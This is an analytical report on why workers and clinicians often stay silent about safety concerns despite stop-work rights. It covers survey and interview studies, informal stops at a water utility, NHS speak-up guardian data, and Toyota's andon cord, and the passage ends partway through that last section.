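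When the oncology staff talked about preventing harm, they always meant harm to a particular patient, and nobody mentioned protecting future patients. If a mistake happened too quickly to stop, they rarely discussed it afterwards, even though doing so could keep the colleague from repeating it with the next patient. The decision rule would predict this, since speaking up can no longer help the first patient but still has the same downsides for the speaker.

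### Leaving it to someone else

Nearly all the oncology staff said that hierarchy made it difficult to speak up. Residents thought it improper to challenge their supervisor's superior and expected the supervisor to do it. If the supervisor said nothing, residents found it almost impossible to speak. One employee at the Richmond refinery similarly left the decision to the head operator.

People also leave decisions to others of their own rank. Psychologists call this the *bystander effect*: people are less likely to help when others are present. In one experiment, 70 percent of people helped a woman in distress when they were the only witness. With someone else present, the share fell to about 40 percent according to an article from IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, but to 7 percent according to a 2017 talk by Phillip Ragain of the RAD Group, reported by EHS Daily Advisor. The two figures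 probably come from different versions of the experiment, since people are less likely to help beside a companion whom the researchers have told to do nothing than beside an ordinary stranger.

Being in a group can discourage people from speaking up in two ways. Each person may feel less responsible because somebody else could act, and each may take the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. A whole crew can make this second mistake if everyone is worried but trying not to show it. Something like this may have happened at Richmond, where one employee stopped arguing because everyone else seemed to agree with the managers.

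Hussain and colleagues (2019) applied the bystander effect to employees deciding whether to raise a problem at work. Unlike strangers in an experiment, coworkers know one another, and one of them is usually in charge. Having someone in charge could make silence more likely, because the others have an obvious person to leave the decision to.

### Futility

The largest count of people who stay quiet because they expect nothing to change comes from Creese, Byrne and colleagues (2021), in *I feel I have no voice*. They invited 5,356 hospital doctors in Ireland to take part in a survey, and 1,070 responded. One question asked whether they would raise concerns about their working conditions if they had any. Of those who answered, 450 said yes, 208 were unsure and 227 said no. The survey asked the last group why, and 200 of them explained:

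| Reason for not raising concerns | Doctors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing would change | 122 | 61% |
| Fear of the consequences | 60 | 30% |
| Both | 18 | 9% |

One newly qualified doctor compared complaining about a lack of resources to complaining about global warming.

The 61 percent probably overstates how common futility is. The researchers called the category "apathy" and seem to have included doctors who had no time or energy left to push for changes. The effort may have deterred those doctors as much as the low chance of success. The most frightened doctors may also have avoided the survey.

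More importantly, the question was about working conditions. One doctor who saw no point in complaining about them said they would "immediately" raise a concern about a patient's care, and had done so before. A junior doctor who speaks up can't fix the Irish health service's funding, but can often get a colleague to check a dose.

Still, people also give up on safety problems. An oncology nurse said you can tell some colleagues "over and over" and nothing changes. Havinga and colleagues found that water company repair crews who couldn't comply with a procedure saw little point in stopping, because the next crew would face the same conditions.

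*Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) tries to explain why such beliefs spread through entire organisations. Organizational silence is the widespread withholding of information about potential problems by employees. *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of the argument, traces the problem to senior managers, who fear criticism, especially from subordinates. Managers may also believe that staff are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation. They therefore ask for few opinions and react badly to the ones they get.

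Employees tell each other how managers react to people who speak up, and conclude that doing so is dangerous, pointless or both. They can easily be wrong. If someone criticises a plan and later misses a promotion, colleagues may assume without evidence that one caused the other, and spread the story. When an employer introduces a new written right, most people will probably trust such stories over the policy document.

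Morrison and Milliken built this theory mainly from earlier research, so their papers don't test it. *The Differential Association Between Leadership Styles and Organizational Silence* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 545 Chinese nurses, suggests that the role of managers is less straightforward. The researchers expected less silence under "transformational" head nurses, who inspire staff to put the group's interests first, but they found more silence, with a correlation of 0.50. Perhaps dissent feels disloyal in a close team with an admired leader. But earlier Chinese research had found the opposite, and one questionnaire can't establish that the leaders caused the silence.

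### Fear, and consideration for others

*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) found that employees most often stayed quiet because they feared others might see them as troublemakers or complainers, which would damage relationships they valued. It drew on interviews with 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes at an American university. Thirty-four of them (85 percent) had at least once felt unable to raise something important with a boss. The topic they most often avoided was the performance or competence of a colleague or boss, as in the Silence Kills surveys.

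Milliken and colleagues interviewed a man who dropped a concern about some policies after being warned that he was becoming a troublemaker, because he couldn't risk losing his job. A third of the oncology staff feared consequences such as an angry reply, a reputation for being difficult or a damaged relationship. Thirteen of the 32 said they would not raise concerns with certain "difficult persons". Nearly half said it mattered whether they could predict the other person's reaction. They found it much easier to challenge a colleague of many years than a visiting surgeon they saw once a year, even if the surgeon might have taken it well.

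Informal penalties could seriously damage the Irish doctors' careers. Doctors below the rank of consultant worked on six-month contracts and needed references from the consultants they might complain about. One pointed out that in such a small country the same consultants would sit on the interview panels for training posts. Some doctors from outside Europe also had to renew their work permits every six months. Even if a hospital promised never to punish a complaint, it would struggle to prove that a lukewarm reference was a reprisal.

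People also stay quiet for reasons other than fear for themselves. In *Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs*, Van Dyne, Ang and Botero (2003) argued that silence is more than the absence of speech. According to Psych Safety's summary, they classified it by motive: *acquiescent silence* comes from resignation, *defensive silence* from fear, and *prosocial silence* from wanting to benefit other people or the organisation.

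Much of the silence described in the oncology interviews was prosocial. Twenty of the 32 participants said the main barrier to speaking up was not wanting to expose or humiliate a colleague in front of patients or other staff. More than a third worried about damaging the patient's trust. One senior doctor thought questioning the chief's authority in front of a patient would do considerably more harm than one missed hand disinfection.

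A promise of no reprisals won't help a nurse who keeps quiet to spare a frightened patient. That nurse needs a way to raise the problem without alarming the patient. Many of the oncology staff tried questions, gestures or other signals, but these didn't always work.

People may also stay quiet out of habit, without thinking about the case in front of them. Detert and Edmondson (2011) described taken-for-granted rules about when it is risky to speak. Schwappach and Gehring, summarizing Detert and Edmondson's earlier research, describe employees' "implicit theories" about how leaders will react, which limit their willingness to speak up whether or not the theories are accurate. For example, an employee who assumes that you never correct the boss in a meeting may never find out that this boss wouldn't mind.

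### Delay and the burden of justification

Stopping work delays it, and the delay usually affects other people too. A gas worker quoted in the title of Weber and colleagues' study said, "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done." Several oncology staff stayed quiet because the colleague at fault was busy or stressed, and one resident felt guilty about taking up time in a short meeting.

In the talk that EHS Daily Advisor reported, Ragain added that people under pressure to produce pay less attention to everything else, and that they like to finish their current task before they deal with a new problem. He thinks this is partly why workers sincerely promise in a safety meeting to speak up and then don't on the job.

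A worker who causes a delay may have to justify it afterwards. A case published by H2Tools (2025), a hydrogen-safety website, shows how this can make even a well-written right ineffective. Written procedures at an unnamed plant allowed operators to start an emergency shutdown without anyone's approval. Operators confirmed that they knew the procedures and had received the training. But when a runaway reaction rapidly raised the pressure and temperature, the operator on duty did not shut the process down. A vapour cloud exploded, injuring people and damaging the plant.

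The operator told investigators that a supervisor should have been there to make the decision. He also said that investigators had often second-guessed earlier shutdowns. Reports on those shutdowns did describe how operators could have fixed the problem while keeping the process running. Some suggested disciplinary action, though the company never took any.

The investigators may have been right about the alternatives, since an engineer with weeks to study the data can often find a better response than an operator could in a few minutes. But operators learned from the reports that a shutdown would lead to criticism. If a shutdown prevents an explosion, the operator has to justify the lost production without being able to prove that the explosion would have happened. IRMI describes the same worry on building sites, where a supervisor may later decide that stopping the job was an overreaction.

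### What a written right changes

Ragain argued that stop-work authority deals only with the fear of formal punishment and leaves workers exposed to informal penalties, such as being shunned by their workmates. As evidence, he cited the RAD Group's finding that 97 percent of workers had the authority but intervened in only 39 percent of the unsafe acts they saw. Workers might have intervened even less without the authority. We can't tell from the published results, because only about 80 of the 2,600 workers lacked it and the results don't report how often those workers stepped in.

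His argument about the downsides of speaking up is stronger, and the decision rule shows why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker sees a crane about to lift a load with a worn sling. He thinks there is a 10 percent chance of an accident, which he rates at 1,000 points of harm, so stopping the lift would avoid 100 points on average. He thinks he has a 30 percent chance of persuading the foreman, so speaking up is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30 points to him.

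Against speaking up, he counts 15 points for the risk of formal punishment, 20 for the foreman's displeasure, 10 for delaying the crew and 10 for having to justify himself afterwards. These total 55, which outweighs the 30 points in favour, so he says nothing. A written right that he fully trusts would remove the 15 points for formal punishment, but the remaining 40 would still outweigh the 30.

| Situation (invented numbers) | Chance of being heeded | Harm avoided | Value of speaking | Personal cost | Decision |
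|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No written right | 30% | 100 | 30 | 55 | Silent |
| Written right | 30% | 100 | 30 | 40 | Silent |
| Written right, and a workmate has a 50% chance of stopping the lift anyway | 30% | 50 | 15 | 40 | Silent |
| Written right, and the sling looks twice as likely to fail | 30% | 200 | 60 | 40 | Speaks up |
| Written right, and a foreman who listens | 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 | Speaks up |

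With the better foreman, the worker would speak up even without the right, because 60 is more than 55. In this example, the right changes the decision only if speaking up is worth between 40 and 55 points. Below that range, the worker stays quiet even with the right. Different numbers would make the right look more or less useful, and nobody has measured these quantities on a real site.

A written right could also help in ways the example leaves out. Havinga and colleagues report that workers in Weber's focus groups could point to a stop-work policy as their reason for stopping. That would make stopping easier to justify as well as reduce the fear of punishment, because "the policy requires it" is easier to say than "I don't trust you". A real stop-work authority should also raise the chance of being heeded to nearly 100 percent, since everyone is supposed to stop. But a worker will believe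 this only if the people in charge have stopped on earlier occasions.

Many policies also make stopping work a duty, and Havinga and colleagues note that this gives employers a way to hold workers accountable after an accident. On paper, this penalizes silence, but the incentive to speak up is probably weak, because a worker is held accountable only if there is an accident and someone can show that he saw the danger beforehand. The duty also gives him a reason to claim that he noticed nothing.

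### Fear against futility

The studies disagree about whether fear or futility matters more. Futility was nearly twice as common as fear among the Irish doctors. In Milliken and colleagues' interviews, fear of a negative label ranked first and the belief that speaking up would make no difference ranked third, according to an NYU Stern news item (2015). In the RAD Group survey, slightly more workers blamed the other person's likely reaction than blamed futility. In the oncology study, a third of participants feared bad consequences, but only "several" mentioned futility.

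Much of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers asked about. The Irish doctors were thinking about staffing, hours and funding, which no single listener could change. The oncology staff and the industrial workers were mostly thinking about a particular person doing something wrong, who could often fix it immediately but might resent the interruption. This would explain why futility dominates among the doctors and fear among the other two groups. Creese and colleagues suggest another explanation, that healthcare organisations are unusually bad at acting on what staff tell them, while fear is the bigger problem in companies. The oncology results don't fit that well, since they also come from hospitals.

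Fear of the other person's reaction therefore looks like the more common obstacle for someone deciding whether to stop an unsafe job, but the evidence isn't strong. The oncology and MBA studies were small and relied on people's explanations of their own behaviour. David Provan, one of Weber's co-authors, said on the podcast episode *How are stop work decisions made?* that the gas industry study was also limited because his team had never watched anyone make such a decision.

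Futility is harder to overcome, however, because people who expect no change see no benefit in speaking up. If the worker with the crane thinks he has no chance of persuading the foreman, even a slight risk or inconvenience will keep him quiet. Of the 200 Irish doctors, 60 gave fear as their only reason. Removing all fear would still have left the other 140 expecting nothing to change.

Fear and a sense of futility often have the same source. At Richmond, when the managers replied that this was an emergency, the employee learned both that they weren't going to rethink the job and that they didn't welcome the question.

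### Speaking up and staying silent as separate choices

*Distinguishing voice and silence at work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021), a meta-analysis of earlier studies, found a correlation of about −0.15 between speaking up and staying silent. If they were simple opposites, it would be close to −1. The decision rule therefore doesn't quite match how people behave, because it treats silence as the opposite of speaking up and implies that anything that encourages one should discourage the other equally.

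Voice and silence also had partly different causes. *Perceived impact*, the belief that one can make a difference, was more strongly related to voice. *Psychological safety*, the belief that one can take a personal risk at work without suffering for it, was more strongly related to silence. So convincing staff that managers will act might mainly produce more suggestions and warnings, while making it safer to speak might mainly reduce the number of concerns people hold back.

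The correlation between voice and silence may be weak partly because staff who see more problems have more chances both to speak and to stay silent, as the Swiss rehabilitation survey showed. This raises both counts and hides some of the opposition between them, so the weak correlation needn't mean that people make two separate decisions about each concern. But differences in exposure can't easily explain why impact is tied more closely to voice and safety more closely to silence, which makes that finding a better reason than the weak correlation to measure voice and silence separately.

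People may also stay quiet without weighing anything at all. *A Multi‐Level Approach to Direct and Indirect Relationships between Organizational Voice Climate*, a study of implicit beliefs about speaking up, points out that the usual remedies for silence assume people deliberately judge how risky and effective speaking up would be. The oncology staff often had only a moment to react, and in a later interview they may describe a calculation they never made. The rule can still predict which circumstances make silence more likely, but a person who stays quiet out of habit won't necessarily respond when an employer changes one of the drawbacks of speaking up.

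## Does a low count of formal stops always mean silence?

A site can have few formal stops because its workers routinely stop jobs without calling it a formal stop. The best evidence comes from Havinga and colleagues' fieldwork at an Australian water utility, where repair crews gave up on jobs so often that new staff learned when to do it as part of the trade. But most of those jobs were awkward or badly timed rather than dangerous, so the study is better evidence that formal counts miss stops than that workers stop dangerous work.

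### Stopping as ordinary work

Jop Havinga spent three months at the utility, studying how its safety rules and paperwork affected work in the field. His findings on stopping come mostly from the department that repairs leaks and burst pipes. He rode along with ten operators in six crews, on different shifts and in areas ranging from densely populated to remote. He also drew on five longer interviews.

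Havinga hadn't planned to study stopping. On the podcast The Safety of Work, he recalled overhearing two fairly new operators discuss how often they should stop a job. They had learned not to do noisy repairs at night and not to worry about handing a big job to the next crew. Havinga realised he had been watching crews stop jobs for weeks, and went back through his notes to see which jobs they had finished.

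He and his colleagues counted as a stop-work decision any case in which a crew considered or decided not to finish a job at the assigned time with its usual members. By that broad definition, stops were common:

- Operators who worked alone, mostly on small leaks, handed over at least part of almost half of the jobs Havinga observed. They passed on several after only looking at the site.
- Two-person crews, who had an excavator for bigger bursts, passed on a similar share of jobs untouched but never handed one over half done.
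- More than half of the days he observed included at least one stop.

The paper doesn't say how many jobs he observed, so it's impossible to know how precise "almost half" is.

Crews gave practical reasons for the stops he saw. Some said that another crew had better equipment or more people, or that the job would run past the end of the shift. Sometimes the repair would have cut off many customers' water around dinner time. In one case the site was inside a rail corridor and nobody had arranged for a railway observer. Operators also told him about stopping because of fatigue, but he never saw this happen.

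The utility's way of assigning jobs made it easy for crews to hand them back. Its dispatch desk relied on reports from the public, who often couldn't describe what was leaking. Sometimes the dispatcher and the crew both expected, before anyone reached the site, that the crew would only look at the problem and work out what the next crew needed. Nobody expected crews to finish every job, and they didn't have to justify handing one back. The operator at the plant with the runaway reaction was in the opposite position, because investigators had often second-guessed earlier shutdowns.

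Operators also knew of colleagues who had stopped work because they were tired, and who hadn't been punished for it. One said that "stopping when you don't feel safe is actually how we do things". Havinga suspects it helped that dispatchers, supervisors and crews shared the planning. When one supervisor hands out the work directly, a worker who gives a job back has to face the person who assigned it.

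A log of formal safety stops would probably have missed nearly all of this, since the crews thought of it as scheduling. But "almost half" can't be compared with the 39 percent from the RAD Group's poll of industrial workers. That figure is a share of unsafe acts, while Havinga's is a share of all jobs, most of which may have been safe enough. As he pointed out on the podcast, a better tool or a bigger team usually makes a job safer as well as easier. Waiting until after dinner to cut off the water is mainly for the customers' convenience. We therefore can't tell from the study how often workers use stop-work authority, or what share of dangerous jobs these crews stopped.

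### The one stop that matched a checklist

The utility had checklists for common hazardous activities, and a crew that couldn't meet a requirement was supposed to cancel the job unless it got special permission. Crews filled in the checklists on a tablet before starting work. All but one crew said that at least one list they had completed that day contained items that were impossible to do. Some ticked those items anyway, some left them blank and some put a cross. Crews also disagreed about what counted as "machinery" and who was an "authorised person". They did the work in much the same way whatever they had entered.

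Havinga saw only one stop that followed from a checklist requirement, the job in the rail corridor. The operator had suspected before leaving the yard that the site was on the train lines. When he arrived and confirmed it, he phoned dispatch and his supervisor to say the job needed a rail observer. He never opened the checklist, because he already knew the rule.

The rail rule worked because stopping could get an observer put in place, which would make the next crew safer. Stopping over the "impossible" items wouldn't have helped, because they would have been just as impossible for the next crew.

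The daily vehicle inspections had similar problems. One operator estimated that a two-person crew would need two hours to do all the checks thoroughly. Operators also said that they lacked the skill to judge some parts and that their depots had nowhere to clean the excavator. They did the checks, but not always carefully. A completed checklist is therefore weak evidence that the crew met every requirement, and an absence of cancelled jobs is weak evidence that the crew was able to meet them all.

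### When no better-equipped crew was free

If a job was urgent and no replacement crew was available, the crew carried on, even if it wasn't ideally equipped. It decided this with dispatch, which knew where the other crews were. Crews were also reluctant to leave a hole they had dug, because they would have to fill it in for someone else to dig out again or leave it open as a hazard to the public. They felt more pressure to continue when customers had no water. Operators at the most remote depot talked most about the burden that an abandoned job put on colleagues, probably because they were more likely to hear what happened to the job afterwards.

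These are the conditions in which a stop matters most for safety. A crew can hand over a damp patch of grass with little trouble, but a flooded street with no other crew free is much closer to the situations stop-work authority is for. Carrying on may still have been the right choice, since a burst main is dangerous too. But frequent stops on easy jobs don't show that the same crew would stop a hard one. At the Richmond refinery, workers stopped jobs over missing protective equipment and bad weather, but nobody formally stopped work on the leaking pipe.

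Havinga accepts that difficult stop-work decisions exist, and expects every organisation to have some of both kinds. The paper also concludes that where stopping is a normal part of work, people are unlikely to need special training or a policy that gives them permission. That seems too strong. The study had no comparison with a utility where stopping was hard, and its operators already believed that people would listen and nobody would punish them. A written policy is meant to create that belief where it is missing.

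### A quiet word instead of a form

Workers may also avoid the formal route because it is unpleasant. For the Lund University master's thesis *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work*, Greenshields (2017) interviewed six people with experience of several hazardous industries in western Canada. Greenshields concluded that formal schemes were well meant but backfired, because a stop led to bureaucracy and possibly a reprimand. People got unsafe work stopped by casually telling a co-worker he was standing somewhere dangerous. An informal warning also carried a risk, because the organisation's reporting system might treat the situation as a near miss.

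Six interviews can show that something happens, but hardly anything about how often. Even if Greenshields had picked the six people at random and they had all said the same thing, the share of all workers who agreed could still plausibly be as low as 61 percent, because at that level six random workers would all agree about one time in 20. People who agree to talk about stop-work schemes are also not a random sample, and may have stronger views than their colleagues. The thesis concludes that the informal approach is more effective, but interviews alone can't establish this, because nobody counted how many quiet words failed or how many hazards passed without one.

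The RAD Group's poll supports part of the argument, since workers said that most of their interventions worked at once. But the 39 percent of unsafe acts in which workers said they stepped in already includes cases where they just had a quiet word with a workmate. Informal fixes can therefore explain why a log of formal stops is nearly empty, but not why workers said they did nothing about many other unsafe acts.

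### What an informal stop loses

Someone who fixes a problem quietly usually leaves no record, so the same problem can come back the next day. Tucker and Edmondson's *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (2003) reports on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine American hospitals, most chosen for their reputation for excellent nursing. The nurses ran into 166 problems, such as missing supplies, broken equipment and incomplete information. In 93 percent of cases they did what they needed to keep caring for the patient, without telling anyone else about the problem or looking into its cause. Only 7 percent of their responses drew attention to the problem, even counting those that only mentioned it to the department responsible.

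One nurse ran out of clean linen on a night shift and took several sets from another unit. Her patients got clean beds, but the other unit had less linen and nobody asked why hers had run out. The nurses spent an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift coping with such failures. Most of those interviewed on the subject felt gratified when they found a way round an obstacle; they weren't lazy or timid. The 93 percent shouldn't be applied to dangerous work, because missing linen is not a lethal hazard. But when a fitter replaces a worn sling without telling anyone, nobody at the site learns why worn slings are in use either.

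Managers can't investigate an event that nobody mentions, but even a formal record doesn't guarantee that they will learn from it. In its 2025 report, the HHS Office of Inspector General found that hospitals investigated few of the harm events they had captured, and made improvements after even fewer.

Raising a concern informally also works only if the other person agrees. South African miners have an unusually broad legal right to leave a workplace they believe is dangerous, without having to show that the danger is imminent. *Communication constraints in the safety system on South African mines* (Coulson and Stewart, 2024) summarises a survey of the sector in which more than 90 percent of workers knew about the right. But workers usually talked to others before withdrawing. Seventy-one percent consulted supervisors and 32 percent consulted their elected safety representative. Forty-five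 percent had personal experience of the right as individuals, so it was used in practice.

Consultation often left safety concerns unresolved. Up to a third of the miners described withdrawing from a workplace and then going back in while they still thought it was dangerous. These miners had spoken up and even stopped work, but the supervisor's view prevailed. The operator at the Avon refinery was in much the same position after he lost the argument for a shutdown. Workers also complained that their safety representatives couldn't take a concern beyond the immediate workplace.

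Workers who use the wrong procedure can also lose legal protection. In a 2018 notice, Unifor Local 2301, a Canadian union branch, warned members about a company card with the instruction to "stop and seek help". Some had used the card believing they were exercising their legal right to refuse unsafe work, and learned afterwards that the company considered it something different. The union advised members always to say that they were invoking the legal right. A casual remark to a foreman is unlikely to make that any clearer than the card did.

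### How to read a zero

Suppose a construction site finishes 12,000 jobs in a year and logs no formal stops. How much we can infer from this depends on how many occasions for a stop there were. If workers formally stop work on a share *p* of those occasions, and each decision is independent, the chance of seeing no stops in *n* occasions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the highest use rate that is still reasonably compatible with zero stops.

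| Occasions in the year | Highest plausible rate of formal stops |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

If workers make no formal stops on *n* occasions, and *n* is more than about 30, the upper 95% confidence limit on their stop rate is close to 3 ÷ *n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this shortcut to surgeons who had never had a particular complication and might conclude that they never would. Workers who usually stop could still record no stops on three occasions, but none on 300 means that they almost never make a formal stop, provided the log is complete.

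The site's managers don't know *n*, and even if they did, the calculation would say nothing about informal stops. They need someone from outside to watch a sample of jobs without warning, and then to ask the crews in private what they had noticed. Four explanations for the zero predict different results:

| Explanation | Jobs that ought to stop | What crews do at those jobs | What other records contain |
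|---|---|---|---|
| Few hazards | Hardly any | Too few cases to tell | Few injuries or complaints |
| Informal fixes | Many | Have a word, change the method or hand over the job | Jobs rescheduled or passed to other crews |
| Silence | Many | Carry on, and say in private that they were worried | Little or nothing |
| Poor logging | Many | Stop formally and tell the supervisor | Stops in supervisors' diaries or radio logs |

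Most sites will have a mixture. Say the observers watch 600 of the 12,000 jobs and find 15 that met the site's own criteria for stopping, which suggests about 300 over the year. At two of the 15, the crew stopped and told the supervisor, who never filled in the form. At six, somebody fixed the problem informally. At four, the crew carried on despite being worried, and at three nobody noticed anything wrong.

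Workers acted on eight of the 12 occasions when they noticed a hazard, a use rate of 67 percent, although the log showed zero. With only 12 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39 to 86 percent. But even this rough check separates the four cases of silence from the three unnoticed hazards.

The inspector general's studies of American hospitals also relied on an outside check. Fierce Healthcare reports that for 18 percent of the events hospitals had missed, staff explained that recording them wasn't standard practice, which is a logging problem rather than silence.

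Observation can also give misleading results, because crews may be more careful with an observer in the passenger seat, and a worker who kept quiet may find it more comfortable to say he saw nothing. Observers could partly avoid these problems by planting a harmless fault. Where nobody can observe the work, other records can at least rule out an explanation. For example, road construction in Ontario went six years without a recorded refusal but drew hundreds of complaints, so neither a lack of hazards nor complete silence is a likely explanation.

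## What has made people use these rights more?

Researchers have tested speak-up training more carefully than any other remedy, and it doesn't reliably change what people do. The biggest reported difference in use is between two car factories. In 2007, workers at a Toyota plant in Kentucky signalled problems about a thousand times as often as workers at a Ford plant in Michigan, but the explanations for that gap are mostly anecdotal.

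A remedy works if it makes people use these rights more often. Many studies measure only whether people feel more confident or willing to use them, which can be misleading. In the Swiss rehabilitation clinics, managers rated themselves more likely than other staff to challenge a senior physician, but they didn't report speaking up significantly more often.

### Training

*A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) found 14 attempts to improve speaking up or psychological safety in healthcare, 11 of which included some teaching. Results were mixed, and the reviewers criticized the lack of objective measures.

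One of the strictest tests was a randomised trial by Raemer and colleagues (2016). Anaesthesiologists attended a workshop on how to word a challenge and took part in a simulated operation designed to give them chances to challenge a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthesiologist. The workshop made no statistically significant difference to how they spoke up, and only 25 percent of participants challenged the other anaesthesiologist. A single null result can't rule out a modest benefit, but it is evidence against the idea that people stay quiet mainly because nobody has taught them what to say.

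An earlier study by Pian-Smith and colleagues used a similar workshop and scenarios, and anaesthesiologists did speak up more. However, the researchers had told them they would get opportunities to practise speaking up, a hint nobody gets on an ordinary working day. Even so, the scores were lower than the researchers expected.

In both studies, participants were less likely to speak up to the circulating nurse, who works outside the sterile area. Fear of a superior can't explain this. O'Donovan and McAuliffe suggest that the anaesthesiologists didn't understand what the nurse's role involved. If so, a course on standing up to authority would address only part of the problem.

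More encouragingly, Thomas and colleagues found that participants who had taken a course on teamwork asked more questions, shared more information and asserted themselves more often in a simulated resuscitation than an untrained control group. These behaviors are useful, but they include a lot of ordinary teamwork as well as challenges to a colleague who is making a mistake.

Training can improve attitudes to speaking up without changing behaviour. O'Connor and colleagues showed interns videos of senior physicians describing times they had struggled to be assertive as interns. In one comparison, interns were more positive about speaking up to seniors after the training than before. But they did no better in exercises with people playing patients, where researchers observed their behaviour.

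Even two measures of attitude can give different results. *Influences of Infection Prevention and Control Practices for Transmissible Infections*, a 2026 review, reports that Stutz and colleagues randomly assigned 85 Swiss operating-room staff to learn about hygiene through simulation or video. Neither method significantly improved psychological safety, but the simulation group reported being more willing to speak up.

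Hospital records avoid the problems of self-report but are hard to interpret. Near misses and serious events needing a full investigation fell markedly after a course run by Johnson and Kimsey. After one run by Shapiro and colleagues, reported concerns about unprofessional behaviour rose over three years. Both changes look like successes, but the first could also mean that staff reported fewer near misses, and the second that behaviour got worse.

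More recent reviews don't settle the matter. *Opportunities for nurses to address employee voice in health care providers* (Kepplinger, Braun and colleagues, 2024) examined nine studies but didn't set out to assess whether the interventions worked. It also cites an earlier review which found that people designing speak-up programmes rarely build on existing research. This may help explain why the results are uneven.

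### How leaders respond

The interviews and accident reports suggest that a leader's reaction to one concern affects whether anyone raises the next. Few studies have tested this directly. Dufresne, whose work O'Donovan and McAuliffe also review, put anaesthesia teams through a simulated emergency and studied the behaviour of the person who led the discussion afterwards. Teams felt less psychologically safe when the leader made negative judgments. Surprisingly, they also felt less safe when the leader balanced opinions with questions in the first ten minutes. O'Donovan and McAuliffe advise leaders to hold back early judgments about how anyone performed.

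Dufresne measured how safe people felt, but people who feel safe may still not speak up. The leaders may also have been more critical of teams that had done badly and already felt exposed.

Sayre and colleagues tested the effect of what leaders say in advance. Nurses watched videos of senior staff asking them to speak up and promising support, then discussed what stopped them and wrote action plans. Their scores on a speaking-up survey improved, as did the lists of behaviours the researchers collected for each nurse, while a control group didn't change. The control group makes this better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, but nurses who have just heard what their bosses want may give more favourable answers. The action plans could also have had a larger effect than the videos.

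Neither study ran the most useful test, which would be to vary how a leader responds to a real concern and then count how many concerns people raise afterward.

### England's Freedom to Speak Up guardians

The National Health Service (NHS) in England gave staff someone else to take concerns to, called a *Freedom to Speak Up guardian*. Guardians take concerns confidentially, press for a timely response and make sure the person who spoke up hears back. The National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report* (2026) reports more than 1,500 guardians and describes this route as especially useful when other routes have failed or feel closed. The figures below come from the National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (2026).

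| Year (April to March) | Cases | About patient safety or quality | Involving perceived reprisal or other detriment | Would speak up again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 7,087 | 2,266 (32.0%) | 5.1% | not given |
| 2019/20 | 16,199 | 3,732 (23.0%) | 3.4% | 85.3% |
| 2021/22 | 20,362 | 3,838 (18.8%) | 4.2% | 85.3% |
| 2023/24 | 32,167 | 6,006 (18.7%) | 4.0% | 79.8% |
| 2024/25 | 38,158 | 6,796 (17.8%) | 2.9% | 79.6% |
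| 2025/26 | 37,770 | 6,618 (17.5%) | 2.9% | 75.9% |

Cases rose more than fivefold in eight years, though they fell by 1 percent in the last year. Cases about patient safety rose nearly threefold, so much of the growth was in other subjects. In 2025/26, about 41 percent of cases involved inappropriate attitudes or behaviour, and a similar share involved workers' own safety or wellbeing. (One case can fall under several headings.) The scheme also spread beyond NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, but that isn't the main reason for the growth, since cases in trusts alone rose from 15,089 in 2019/20 to 33,609 in 2025/26.

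Staff use the guardians, but the counts don't show that staff now raise a larger share of their concerns. The counts may have risen because more people had heard of the scheme, more had gone wrong at work, or staff had given up on raising concerns with their managers. The last column of the table covers only people who gave feedback, about 10,400 in 2025/26. The share who said they would speak up again has fallen since 2019/20, but almost all of the fall is matched by a rise in people who said "maybe" or "I don't know". The share who said they would not speak up again barely changed, from 2.6 to 2.8 percent.

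Guardians also hear about only a small part of what goes wrong. NHS Providers' *NHS Staff Survey results 2025* (2026) reports that 34 percent of staff had seen errors, near misses or incidents that could have hurt someone. If the respondents were typical of the 1.5 million staff invited, that is about half a million people, while guardians received 6,618 patient-safety cases. Staff presumably reported most of those incidents to a manager or through an incident system, or didn't report them at all.

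Confidence in speaking up fell slightly as guardian cases rose. The latest NHS Staff Survey (2026), which 766,285 people answered in autumn 2025, asked both whether staff felt safe to raise a concern and whether they expected anything to happen:

| Share of staff in NHS trusts who | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| feel safe to speak up about anything that concerns them | 62.1% | 60.3% |
| are confident their organisation would address it | 49.8% | 47.6% |
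| feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice | 75.2% | 71.1% |
| are confident their organisation would address those | 59.5% | 55.5% |

All four figures were at a five-year low. The difference between feeling safe and expecting action, which the National Guardian's Office calls the "action gap", is about 13 percentage points for concerns in general and 16 for clinical ones. The same survey found that 68 percent of staff thought their immediate manager took effective action to help with problems, up from 65 percent in 2021. So staff seem to have less faith in the wider organisation than in their own manager, although the questions differ.

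Guardians mainly make it safer to raise a concern, but the organisation still has to act on it. Guardians may have kept confidence from falling further. But the NHS's standard contract requires them, so there is no obvious group of similar trusts without guardians to use as a comparison.

The National Guardian's Office, which trained and supported the guardians, closed on 30 June 2026, but the guardians remain. According to NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up*, organisations are now responsible for their guardians' development, NHS England hosts the basic training and collects the data, and the Care Quality Commission checks trusts' arrangements during inspections. Patient Safety Learning, a charity, warned that people might see NHS England as "marking their own homework". NHS England has also paused national data collection from primary care and independent providers for 2026/27,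 so the next total will probably be lower even if nobody's behaviour changes.

### The andon cord

Toyota's assembly lines have an *andon cord*, which workers pull when something is wrong. (Toyota has been replacing the cords with buttons.) Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026) explains the sequence:

1. A worker sees that they can't complete a step properly and pulls the cord.
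2. A team leader comes over while the line keeps moving.
3. The two of them try to fix or contain the problem.
4. If they can't do so before the car reaches a fixed point, the line stops.

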